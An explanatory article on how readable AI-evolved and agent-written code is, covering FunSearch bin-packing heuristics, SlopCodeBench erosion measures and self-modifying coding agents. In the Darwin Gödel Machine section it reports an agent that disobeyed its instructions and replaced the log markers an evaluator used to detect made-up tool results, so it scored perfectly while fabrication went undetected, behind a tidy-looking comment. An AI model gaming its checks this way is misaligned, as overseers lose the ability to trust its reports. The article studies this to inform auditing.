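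Crossover swaps random pieces of code regardless of what they do. A language model instead reads two complete functions and writes a third, usually with sensible variable names, familiar loops and comments. FunSearch favours shorter programs only among those with the same score on every test input, so this preference only mildly limits bloat.

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, works on much longer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that it keeps a population of programs, has a language model propose edits to some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user normally supplies and AlphaEvolve can't modify. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, which are often thousands of lines long.

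Programs from such systems don't seem to grow as quickly as evolved trees. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four similar systems. On mathematical tasks, the best program at the end of a run was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program. On competitive programming tasks, where the starting programs were already large, length hardly changed. But each run lasted only 100 rounds, while Langdon's trees grew for thousands of generations.

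### Eleven branches and two thresholds

The most detailed attempt to explain such programs is Herrmann and Pallez's study of online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each one into a bin with enough space before the next arrives, using as few bins as possible. A standard rule called BestFit picks the fullest bin that has room. FirstFit picks the first bin with room, and WorstFit picks the emptiest bin already in use.

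FunSearch evolved a function that gives every bin with enough room a score, and the surrounding program picks the bin with the highest score, or the first of them if there is a tie. One of these functions, c12, is for bins of capacity 150 and items whose sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. It has 11 branches:

| Space left after adding the item | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
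| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 18 | 0.98 |
| 19 or 20 | 0.98 |
| 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and three bins have 45, 60 and 150 units of space left, and the last is empty. Adding the item would leave 5, 20 and 110 units, so the scores are 2, 0.98 and 0.99, and the program picks the bin with 45. If that bin weren't there, the program would open the empty bin and skip the one with 60, even though the item would fit in it.

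This apparent mistake makes sense because no item is smaller than 20. Putting the item of size 40 in the bin with 60 free units would leave 20, which only an item of exactly 20 could use, and only one item in 81 has that size. If the program leaves the bin alone, a later item of 53 to 60 could fill it almost completely, and about one item in ten is in that range.

The six branches for 8 to 21 units give different scores, but the differences never affect which bin is chosen, because an empty bin is always available and scores 0.99, higher than any bin in this range. The surrounding program supplies the empty bins, so a reader can't learn this from c12 alone and may take the scores for careful gradations.

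That leaves two thresholds, at about 7 and 21. The simplified rule puts each item in the fullest bin that would have at most 7 units left. If there is no such bin, it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 left. Herrmann and Pallez compared this rule with c12 on 1,000 sequences of 500 items. The two used the same number of bins on 68.8% of the sequences and never differed by more than one.

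Both programs used about 2% fewer bins than BestFit on average. But c12 does worse than BestFit on sequences of fewer than 90 items, because it keeps bins open for well-fitting items that may never arrive. Someone could understand every branch of c12 without realizing that it does worse on short sequences.

### Four lines that took experiments to understand

The second heuristic, c14, is for bins of capacity 100 and items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, which here means that they cluster around 40. With clearer names, the core of it amounts to this:

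```python
score = (space - 100)**2 / item + space**2 / item**2 + space**2 / item**3
score[space > item] = -score[space > item]
score[1:] -= score[:-1]
return score
```

Here `space` lists the room left in each bin. The first line nearly always gives fuller bins higher scores. The second line makes the score negative unless the item fits exactly. If the function stopped there, the program would put an item in a bin it fills exactly, if there was one, and would otherwise almost always open a new bin, which would pack very badly.

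The choice of bin therefore depends mostly on the third line, which subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. A bin now scores well if it is fairly empty or if the previous bin is fairly full. It is not obvious why the previous bin should matter, since the order of the list does not affect how well an item fits.

For example, take an item of size 40 and three bins with 45, 70 and 100 units left, the last of them empty. Swapping the first two bins changes the decision:

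| Space left, in list order | Scores before subtracting | Final scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 70, 100 | −76.9, −25.6, −6.4 | −76.9, 51.3, 19.2 | The bin with 70 |
| 70, 45, 100 | −25.6, −76.9, −6.4 | −25.6, −51.3, 70.5 | The empty bin |

A reader can work out a single decision like this with a calculator. But a run involves thousands of items, and each decision changes the list for the next one. Herrmann and Pallez, specialists in scheduling, write that at the third line they could no longer interpret the program from its code. They turned to experiments, several of which failed and don't appear in the article.

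The successful ones compared c14 with WorstFit item by item, on 50,000 items. When neither opened a new bin, they usually chose the same bin. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit didn't, mostly in cases where WorstFit would have left less than about 21 units of space.

They concluded that, roughly, c14 puts an item in a bin that it fits exactly, if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the emptiest bin in which the item would leave more than about 21 units free, and if there is none, it opens a new bin. The number 21 appears nowhere in the code. The description is also approximate. In the example above, a program that followed it would choose the bin with 70 units in both orders, because the item would leave 30 free there.

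Herrmann and Pallez point out that they would have needed the same experiments to understand a black box. They judged interpretability by whether someone could have predicted from the code that it would beat BestFit. Many human-written heuristics would probably fail this test too, since researchers often find out how well a packing rule works by running it. But the person who wrote a rule can usually say what it was meant to do.

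A third heuristic comes from a later system, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), in which a language model evolves a description in words alongside the code. The heuristic's score for a bin depends only on the item and that bin, not on neighbouring bins, but the formula combines exponentials, a square root and a special case for very small items. Herrmann and Pallez still found it hard to explain. The comments in the code don't help much. One describes a term as a way "to penalize large bins", but the term adds 0.5 to the score of any bin with more than four times as much space as the item needs, which makes the program more likely to choose that bin.

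### A replacement with two parameters

Herrmann and Pallez then wrote their own rule with two thresholds, *a* and *b*. If an item would leave at most *a* units free in some bin, it goes in the fullest such bin. Otherwise, it goes in a bin that would have roughly *b* units or more left, chosen by FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit. If no bin in use qualifies, the rule opens a new one.

They tried many values of a and b for each distribution of item sizes and kept the best:

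| Item sizes | Rule | a | b | Margin over evolved heuristic | Margin over BestFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 100, equally likely | FirstFit version | 5 | 24 | 0.71% over c12 | 2.71% |
| Clustered around 40 | WorstFit version | 1 | 21 | 0.12% over c14 | 3.39% |

The new rule beats the evolved heuristics by only small margins. Its main advantage is that it comes with an explanation. It should work when there are many items and few small ones, because a small gap is then almost certainly wasted. People can also adapt it to other item sizes by choosing new thresholds. Tuning took a few minutes on a laptop. On one of the other distributions the researchers tried, c14 did so badly that its results didn't fit on their graph.

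The comparison is a little unfair to FunSearch, though. Herrmann and Pallez already knew that BestFit could be beaten, and they concede that this may have helped them. They also found their two thresholds by studying evolved programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had noticed the general strategy too, reporting that several heuristics fill a bin only when the fit is very tight, to avoid leaving small gaps. So people got an idea from reading the code, although for c14 they needed experiments to identify the rule.

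### A program that led to a theorem

Mathematicians have had more success with some other evolved programs. In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of permutations (orderings of n items) with a large d-invariant, a number from algebra that a computer can calculate quickly. The best construction they knew gave a d-invariant of 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n.

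The mathematicians began with FunSearch and asked the language model to keep the code short. One run, which they scored only on n = 11, produced a few lines in which one sequence starts at `n // 3`, meaning n divided by 3 and rounded down. This gave 17 for n = 11 but only 13 for n = 13. A second run changed the start to `n // 4` and reached 21 for n = 13. Both 11 // 3 and 13 // 4 equal 3, and when the mathematicians tried other starting points by hand, 3 seemed to work best for every n, even though the code makes the best starting point look as if it depends on n. The function also returned three permutations when the task needed two, and the evaluator ignored the third.

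They then ran AlphaEvolve overnight, scoring each program on every n from 10 to 50. They had not asked for short code this time, and the winning program was long. It contained a search routine that they believe almost never runs, and a second search that tries many constructions but always chooses the same one.

When n is a power of 2, the small part that produces the result can be described simply as the numbers from 0 to n − 1, in order, with the binary digits of each reversed. For n = 8, the number 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4. The whole list is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7, and the second permutation is the same list backwards.

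For n = 2ᵐ, the d-invariant of this pair is m × 2ᵐ⁻¹. For n = 1,024, this is 5,120, compared with 2,044 for the earlier construction. The mathematicians proved that the pattern holds for every power of 2. They also proved that the permutations between the two in the pair, in a standard ordering, form a hypercube whose dimension is at least half the largest possible.

*AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) describes the same case from the point of view of one of the mathematicians. The mathematicians had a program that worked but didn't know why. They had to "decompile" it into something with human meaning, which took several days.

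The researchers had already found the same pair for n = 8, but they noticed the pattern only when they had a program that produced such pairs for larger n. This supports the claim that people can learn more from a program than from a list of solutions. AlphaEvolve had also produced programs that computed the digit reversal more directly, but the winning program did not descend from them. They scored badly because they did poorly when n wasn't a power of 2. The evaluator measured only performance, so the search passed over programs that were probably easier to explain.

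The mathematicians could also ignore most of the winning program once they had understood the construction and proved that it works. An auditor who had to approve the program itself would need to find out what the unused search routine does and when it might run.

In a similar case, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed a symmetry in a FunSearch function, which treated 12 coordinates as four groups of three. A search limited to solutions with this kind of symmetry raised a lower bound in combinatorics from 2.2184 to 2.2202. The bound had been 2.2180 before FunSearch, so most of the improvement came after people had read the code.

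Such cases seem to be exceptions, as Ellenberg and colleagues write that small improvements found by these systems are typically hard to interpret. FunSearch's best-known result is a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, no three of them in a line. Ellenberg helped develop FunSearch, but he and his colleagues still can't explain why the set is so large, and they think there may be no explanation. Their own program was interpretable, greatly improved on earlier results and worked for every power of 2, and they suspect these properties are connected. If so, readers will find an underlying idea mostly in programs that capture a general pattern, and much less often in programs that gain a fraction of a percent through tuning.

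### Constants and comments that mislead

Much of what these systems do is tuning. Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model classify every edit in their runs, and the most common type was changing numerical constants. On mathematical tasks, the best program typically had 1.7 times as many constants as the starting program. They also took programs from the middle of runs and gave a standard optimisation method 24 attempts to adjust the constants. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the run's final result.

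Often the best explanation for a constant such as 0.97 is that it scored well. About 30% of the lines that the language models added were identical to lines deleted earlier from the same program's ancestors. When Pelleriti and colleagues repeated the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs ten times each, the model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. Many details of an evolved program therefore depend on chance in a single sample. However, the best programs were typically only four to six edits away from the starting program, so a person could read their entire history.

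Programs that compute the same mapping can also look very different. In one of Brown and colleagues' runs, 73 programs computed only 26 mappings. The successful program came with more than 600 words of documentation, including a sketch of why the mapping can be reversed. The researchers think this could help someone write a proof if they check it carefully. In unsuccessful runs on another problem, the models sometimes gave a mapping the name of a different one from the literature.

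### Following the search instead of the code

People who use these systems usually can't read most of the programs the systems produce. Eleven mathematicians ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months, and Bäuerle and colleagues designed an interface for them that draws pictures of each program's output. The pictures let users see roughly what a program does without reading it. This may be the quickest way to spot an interesting solution to a geometric problem, but a picture shows only the output for particular inputs, not what the program would do with others.

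Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, tried to make the search itself easier to follow. They first watched eight engineers and researchers explore a run of 50 programs in an existing interface. One said there was lots of information but none of it helped. An expert on the team used to paste code into ChatGPT to find out what the idea was. The most useful information was the language model's short descriptions of its own edits, which were hard to find in the interface.

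EvoMaestro displays the programs as a family tree, groups them by strategy and highlights large improvements. Users can ask a language model to explain a program or compare two. They can also suggest a change, merge two programs or stop the search from building on one.

Twelve people tried both EvoMaestro and the older interface for 25 minutes each. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well they could understand the search at 6.2 on average with EvoMaestro and 4.65 with the older interface. They also reported a lower mental workload with EvoMaestro. They rated the chat that explains code highest of its features.

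These are people's impressions of their own understanding. The study didn't test whether they could predict what a program would do or find a fault in it, and Liang and colleagues warn that the generated explanations may be plausible but wrong. They also haven't shown that the interface can handle thousands of programs. In their longest demonstration, one of the researchers spent about 16 hours over a week guiding a search that produced just over 200 programs.

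## Code that coding agents extend again and again

An evolutionary search such as FunSearch revises a program to raise a fixed score, but most software changes because somebody wants it to do something new. Whoever extends it has to build on earlier decisions. If only a coding agent extends the code, nobody tidies it unless the agent does.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to code when agents extend it again and again. It contains 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. At first the tool only has to find text in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches that match the structure of code, automatic corrections, and three more languages. An agent that tied its first version closely to Python then has to rewrite much of it or work around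 it.

The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, and the agent never sees the tests. It starts each checkpoint with no memory of the earlier ones and has only the new specification and the code it wrote before, much like a programmer who takes over a project from someone who has left.

### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues give every function a mass, which combines its cyclomatic complexity with its length:

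mass = complexity × √lines

Structural erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a small search tool has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_options` | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| `search_file` | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| `print_match` | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

Only the first function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 200 / 250 = 0.8. The measure depends heavily on where an agent puts new code. Suppose a new feature needs 11 lines with five decisions. If the agent adds them to `search_file`, that function reaches a complexity of 11 and a mass of 66, and erosion rises to 266 / 286 = 0.93. If the agent writes a separate function instead, erosion falls to about 0.74.

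Verbosity is simpler to calculate:

verbosity = (lines that break a rule or duplicate other code) / all lines

The 137 rules cover patterns such as a variable that the program uses only once. If 50 lines of a 200-line program break a rule and 30 are duplicates, with 10 lines in both groups, verbosity is (50 + 30 − 10) / 200 = 0.35.

### How the code changed

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the complexity of the worst function rose from 27.5 to 69. The density of lines that break a rule hardly changed, so individual lines didn't get noticeably worse, but duplication grew by 96%.

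In one program that manages computing resources, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 extended the `main` function at all eight checkpoints, from 38 lines to 240 and from a complexity of 13 to 92. The first version read the user's options with a standard Python library, but the last uses a hand-written loop with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, such as one for `--role admin` and another for `--role=admin`. A short helper function could have replaced all 14 branches.

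Anyone who knows Python can read one of these branches in a few seconds. But an auditor has to compare all 14 closely to check whether they do the same thing, and it is tempting to skim after the first few.

Orlanski, in *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, blames verbose code on agents' habit of copying and pasting code instead of refactoring it, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. Training may also contribute. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve model-written code, notes that models trained on human ratings gain much of their reward by writing longer answers, and that a common reinforcement learning method has a bias that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. But the studies behind these findings didn't look at code quality, so the link to verbose code is a guess.

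### The comparison with human code

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, at up to 30 points in each project's history.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
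| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Human code gets worse too, and verbosity rises in human projects almost as often as in agents' programs, though much more slowly.

The growth explains less than half of the 0.34 gap in erosion between agents and people. An average problem has between five and six checkpoints, so a rise of 0.026 per checkpoint adds roughly 0.12 from the first to the last. Most of the gap must therefore already exist at the first checkpoint, when the agent has no code of its own to extend. Erosion is a share, though, so it understates how much harder the whole program becomes to read. A program with 24 complex functions takes much more work to read than one with four, even if the share is the same.

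The comparison is also uneven because the agents' programs are new and small, while many of the repositories are large and have been maintained for years. One sprawling `main` function makes up much of a small program's mass but hardly any of a big framework's. Mean erosion differed little by popularity, at 0.33 for the least popular projects and 0.37 for the most popular, but even a hobby project may be older and larger than a benchmark program. The steps also differ. A checkpoint adds a whole feature, while the change between two points in a repository's history can be almost anything. It would be fairer to give people the same 36 problems, and some of them would probably write a sprawling `main` function too.

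High verbosity isn't always bad for readers. The popular machine learning library Transformers scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' mean, because it has a separate implementation for each family of models. This arguably makes a single model easier to understand, since readers don't have to trace shared functions through the whole library.

### How far instructions change the scores

Orlanski and colleagues normally told agents only to implement the specification. They also tried a prompt that warned against sloppy code, including functions that do everything, heavy nesting and long if-else ladders. With this prompt, GPT-5.5's mean erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human mean, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21.

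However, GPT-5.5 also solved fewer checkpoints with the prompt. Its strict solve rate, which counts a checkpoint only if the program passes all its tests and those of every earlier checkpoint, fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, or from 29 checkpoints to 18. GPT-5.4 solved three fewer checkpoints, and GPT-5.3 Codex solved no fewer even though its erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42. One early mistake can make a program fail every later checkpoint of a problem, so some of GPT-5.5's drop may be due to chance. The prompt mostly made the agents' initial code cleaner and did not slow the later decline, although GPT-5.4's code improved between the first checkpoint and the last.

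The starting code may matter as well. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) compares two software architectures and reports that how much a prompt affects the code's structure depends on the architecture.

Whenever an agent changed code in *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026), it received a list of the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and a request to bring them below that limit. Other agents received the same general advice about readable code but no measurements. On 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems, three of the four models ended with an erosion between 0.43 and 0.70 when they had only the advice. With the measurements, erosion was close to zero. The advice alone lowered the erosion of the fourth model, Claude Haiku 5.5, by 0.38, to 0.05.

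But an agent can lower its erosion without making the code easier to read. `read_options` in the example above has a complexity of 20, and therefore 19 decisions. An agent can split it into four functions that run one after another, with complexities of 6, 6, 6 and 5. Erosion drops from 0.8 to 0, but a reader still has to follow the same 19 decisions and also has to jump between functions.

Chapados and colleagues checked for this by merging every function with only one caller into that caller, in both sets of programs. For the three models with high erosion, only 8–18% of the difference remained, so much of the improvement came from splitting functions. But total branching also fell by 14–21%, so the agents also simplified some of the logic. Splitting can help readers too, if the pieces make sense. Chapados and colleagues read the 20 largest reductions from two of the models and judged that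 17 had divided the code into named concepts that a programmer could test separately.

They found no clear loss of correctness. In a version that also reported lines the agent's own tests had missed, the share of hidden tests that the programs passed fell by an average of 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −3.6 to +0.1 for the change. A different statistical analysis of the same data showed a small loss. So cleaner structure may reduce correctness slightly, but much less than GPT-5.5's results suggest.

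### Scores for newer models

The models in the original study are no longer the latest. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* is a leaderboard with later results, some of which appear here next to the older GPT-5.5:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Strict solve rate | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
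| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Verbosity has fallen a lot, and at its highest setting GPT-6 Astra scores below the human mean of 0.19. Erosion has hardly fallen, and none of the newer models comes near the human mean of 0.34. Opus 5.5 and Astra both wrote less eroded code with more reasoning effort, so part of the problem may be that agents work on structure only when they have plenty of effort to spare.

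The verbosity scores of old and new models may not be strictly comparable, because Snorkel AI lists 205 rules for wasteful code, compared with 137 in the original study. The leaderboard also doesn't show which prompt each entry used, and some of its older entries match the runs with quality prompts. It doesn't yet include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Shorter functions and similar files

AI code looks much better in other large comparisons with human code. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 Python, Java and C functions from public repositories, gave language models each function's description and first line, and had them write the rest. The models' functions had about half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity of the human ones.

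This doesn't contradict the results from SlopCodeBench, because the models wrote each function once and never had to extend it. They also saw only a short description, whereas the human-written functions may have picked up special cases over years of use. Some of the extra human code probably serves a purpose. The models were also old and fairly small, including GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Short functions can still have faults. Improta and colleagues gave 600 tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and ran automatic checking tools on its code. The tools reported defects on about two thirds of the tasks and security weaknesses on about one third. The tasks came from a set the researchers had selected as prone to such problems, so the rates for ordinary code should be lower.

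Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, looked at code that people had kept. They searched GitHub for comments that credit an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and found 19,816 files. They matched the AI-written parts with older human code from the same repositories. The differences were small on more than 50 measures. AI code had more comments and less duplication across files.

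Part of this similarity comes from the method. Mao and colleagues matched code by length, usually to within 20%, so they couldn't have found that AI code is much longer or shorter. Their sample also leaves out AI code that nobody labelled. But the main difference from SlopCodeBench is probably that a programmer chose what to ask for, what to keep and where to put it. This suggests that AI code need not erode if someone looks after it, but it is little evidence of what happens when a system extends its own code without that care.

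### Whether agents' code is harder to build on

Erosion and verbosity describe the text of a program. A more direct test of readability is whether the next programmer can change the program successfully. In SlopCodeBench, the next programmer is the same agent, and erosion barely predicted whether it would pass the next checkpoint (a correlation of −0.02). The number of lines predicted this somewhat better (−0.21). Longer programs also cost more to extend (0.50), while erosion was only weakly related to cost (0.17). At this scale, eroded code doesn't seem to hinder the agents much.

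Patel and colleagues used a framework called CodeThread to compare agents' success on human and agent code, keeping the task the same so that its difficulty wouldn't affect the comparison. They started from a real request to fix or extend a software project, emptied the functions that the change would involve, and had an agent write them again from a description. They kept the new version only if it passed the project's existing tests and didn't already fulfil the request. The agent then attempted the request twice, once starting from the human functions and once from its own.

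Patel and colleagues did this for 1,377 tasks from 78 projects, with four models from 2025 and early 2026. The success rate was lower on agent code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2% to 32.0%, for GLM 4.7 on one benchmark. The largest gain was 6.2 points, but it came from a set of 16 tasks, where it amounts to a single task. On average, success fell by about 8 points on refactoring tasks and 4 points on bug fixes.

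The disadvantage had many exceptions. In 454 cases the agent succeeded on only one of the two versions, and in over a third of these that version was the agent code. Each attempt ran only once, so some of these differences are due to chance.

Standard metrics did not explain the gap, and changes to input checks and error handling explain only part of it. Patel and colleagues examined 262 cases in which only the human version led to success and the agent's version behaved or worked differently. Using a language model as a judge, they attributed about a fifth of the failures to such differences and about three quarters to something else.

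The tests may also favour the human code. Programmers wrote them for a project that contained the human functions, so a test may require a particular kind of error message. If the agent's function reports the same problem in another reasonable way, the later change can fail the test even though the agent's code is no harder to maintain. The finding is still useful, since real projects have such requirements too, but in that case the agent's mistake was to miss a convention, and its code could still be readable.

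Another approach is to vary the quality of code while keeping its behaviour the same. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built six pairs of repositories this way. For some pairs, they had an agent add to clean code the kinds of problems that build up when nobody reviews changes. For others, they had an agent clean up a messy repository, for example by breaking up a class of 2,800 lines. Chapados and colleagues cite this study when they write that current benchmarks can't yet demonstrate that better code quality makes code more correct. They expect the benefit to appear in much larger programs, but this hasn't been tested yet.

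All these experiments measure how well agents cope with code, and none had people maintain it. Patel and colleagues considered asking programmers to extend the agents' code, but they would have needed many, and some would have known the projects better than others. Agents are a doubtful substitute for human readers. An agent can reread a 240-line function at every step, which would bore a person, so its success on eroded code doesn't show that a person could follow the same code. Nor does an agent's failure show that a person would fail, because a person might notice an odd error message and ask a colleague why it is there.

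## Agents that rewrite the software they run in

A coding agent's scaffold is also a program, so an agent can extend it like any other codebase. Each edit may affect how well the agent makes the next one. Recent systems try an edit and see whether the agent does better, whereas the Gödel machine would need a proof before each edit.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known of these systems comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It starts with one simple agent, which is a language model with a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. Every agent that can still edit code goes into an archive, and each new agent takes four steps:

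1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then describes one improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement in a copy of its own Python code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on up to 200 if it does well.

The main text describes the parent as proposing its own improvement. In the version that ran, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, wrote the proposals. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

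1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + children)

where the score is the share of tasks solved and only children that can edit code count. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four children, its weight would be 0.1. An agent that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.047. If these three were the whole archive, their chances would be about 77%, 15% and 7%, so weak agents occasionally get a turn.

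Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. It rose to 39.0% when the original agent made all the edits, so much of the gain didn't depend on agents becoming better editors.

### Six edits on the winning line

Only six edits separate the best agent from the first one, and Zhang and colleagues print all of them. The line counts below are additions minus deletions and exclude tests.

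| Edit | What it does | Net lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects patches that are empty or change only tests, and tries again | 73 |
| 2 | Lets the agent view part of a file | 57 |
| 3 | Lets it replace one piece of text instead of the whole file | 30 |
| 4 | Summarises the conversation when it gets too long for the model | 77 |
| 5 | Collects several candidate patches and picks one using test results | 41 |
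| 6 | Shows the model its earlier attempts and their scores | 30 |

The code totals 308 lines, plus 196 lines of tests. It is conventional Python with sensible names, and a programmer could probably read all of it in an afternoon. But it grew unevenly. The function that runs the agent went from 17 lines to 116, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 1 to 12, just enough to count towards structural erosion.

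Careful reading also turns up several faults. In slightly simplified form, the first edit recognises a test file like this:

```python
is_test = (path.startswith('tests/')
           or path.startswith('test_')
           or path.endswith('_test.py'))
```

Many projects keep tests in subfolders. Under this rule, `src/tests/test_login.py` counts as ordinary source code, so a patch that changes only that file passes the check. The agent wrote tests for the check, but the example test files in them are all in a top-level `tests` folder.

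The first edit sets a maximum of three attempts, and the fifth adds a target of three candidate patches. Each attempt produces at most one candidate, so with these default settings the target never has any effect, though a reader could easily assume that the agent keeps trying until it has three candidates.

According to its description, the fourth edit "keeps tool results as is for accuracy", but the code keeps only the last two messages and replaces everything before them, including tool results, with a summary. If those two messages are too long for the model, the function calls itself again, with no limit on the number of calls. The instructions to o1 had ruled out `while True` loops because they could leave the agent stuck, and this recursion can do the same.

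These faults are minor, and a person can find them because the code is short. But they remained in an agent that had more than doubled its score, because faults lower a benchmark score only when they affect its tasks.

### A full record and a harmless-looking edit

In their discussion of safety, Zhang and colleagues note that the archive makes every modification traceable, but they also warn that repeated self-modification could lead to "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic". Both can be true because a complete record of edits doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the resulting program. After six edits, the winning agent is still far from what they warn about.

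A record of edits also doesn't show why an edit helped. Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of the same feature, such as more precise file editing, could lead to very different scores. In the series of versions that led to the winning agent, the score fell twice before it recovered.

In a separate experiment, the system's task was to fix a fault in how Claude 3.5 Sonnet used tools. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result without running anything. To detect this, the scaffold added markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran, and the evaluator looked for the same markers in the model's own text.

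One agent got a perfect score after two edits. It had replaced the markers that the evaluator used to detect made-up results with a different log format, although its instructions were to leave them alone. The model could still make up results, but the evaluator could no longer detect them. The new code is clear, and its comment reads "Use structured format instead of text markers". Anyone who saw only this edit would probably take it for tidying. A reader has to know what the evaluator looks for to recognise the trick, as Zhang and colleagues did.

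### An improvement procedure that changes too

People wrote the step in which o1 turns a failed task into a proposal, and the agents couldn't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by putting the part that solves tasks and the part that edits code into one program. The editing part can rewrite both parts, including itself. People still control the tests and, in the main experiments, how agents are chosen as parents for new ones.

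During their runs, the programs added a persistent memory and ways to track their own performance. Zhang and colleagues then took programs that had evolved while reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The programs were still good at producing better agents there, and nearly all the benefit came from the part that does the editing.

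Auditors have more to read when an agent can edit its own improvement procedure, because they have to reread it whenever it changes. They need to read a fixed procedure only once, and can learn something from it about every later generation. Notes in a persistent memory can also influence later edits, even though they aren't code.

Many other self-editing agents appeared in 2026. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) proposes a common framework for them and cites systems that revise their memory, their verification steps or a robot's scaffold.

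### Choosing edits by reading the code

Most of these systems run new agents on tasks to decide which ones to build on. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ELITE, which skips these runs. In each of ten generations, a language model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven improvements. The agent makes each one separately, starting from the same version. Scripts then discard versions that don't compile, can't load their tools or change files they shouldn't.

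The model compares the remaining versions, reads the most promising patches in full, and combines the compatible parts into one new agent. This agent replaces the old one if it passes a few more automatic checks.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. All three used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and started from the same scaffold. The two older systems could use results from 60 tasks in SWE-bench Pro to guide their search. The other two benchmarks served only as a final test.

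| System | Task runs during search | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | – | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 810 | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 800 | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 0 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

So a model can read a scaffold well enough to improve it without seeing how the new versions perform. In one generation, one version of the shell tool reported whether a command had failed but timed out on long outputs, while another returned long outputs but not the failure code. The model combined them into a tool that did both. In another run, it narrowed a text-replacement feature. When asked to replace `timeout_s` in a file that didn't contain it, the original version would change `timeout_ms` instead.

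Choosing between versions contributed only a little to this success. When ELITE made a single improvement per generation and kept it if it passed the scripts' checks, it still reached 81.7% on SWE-bench Pro, though in only one run. Without the automatic checks, the full system ended at 59.4%, slightly below where it started. In a run Ren and colleagues examined closely, two of the five new agents ELITE accepted were worse than the ones they replaced. The model was evidently good at spotting things to improve but couldn't reliably tell whether a change would help.

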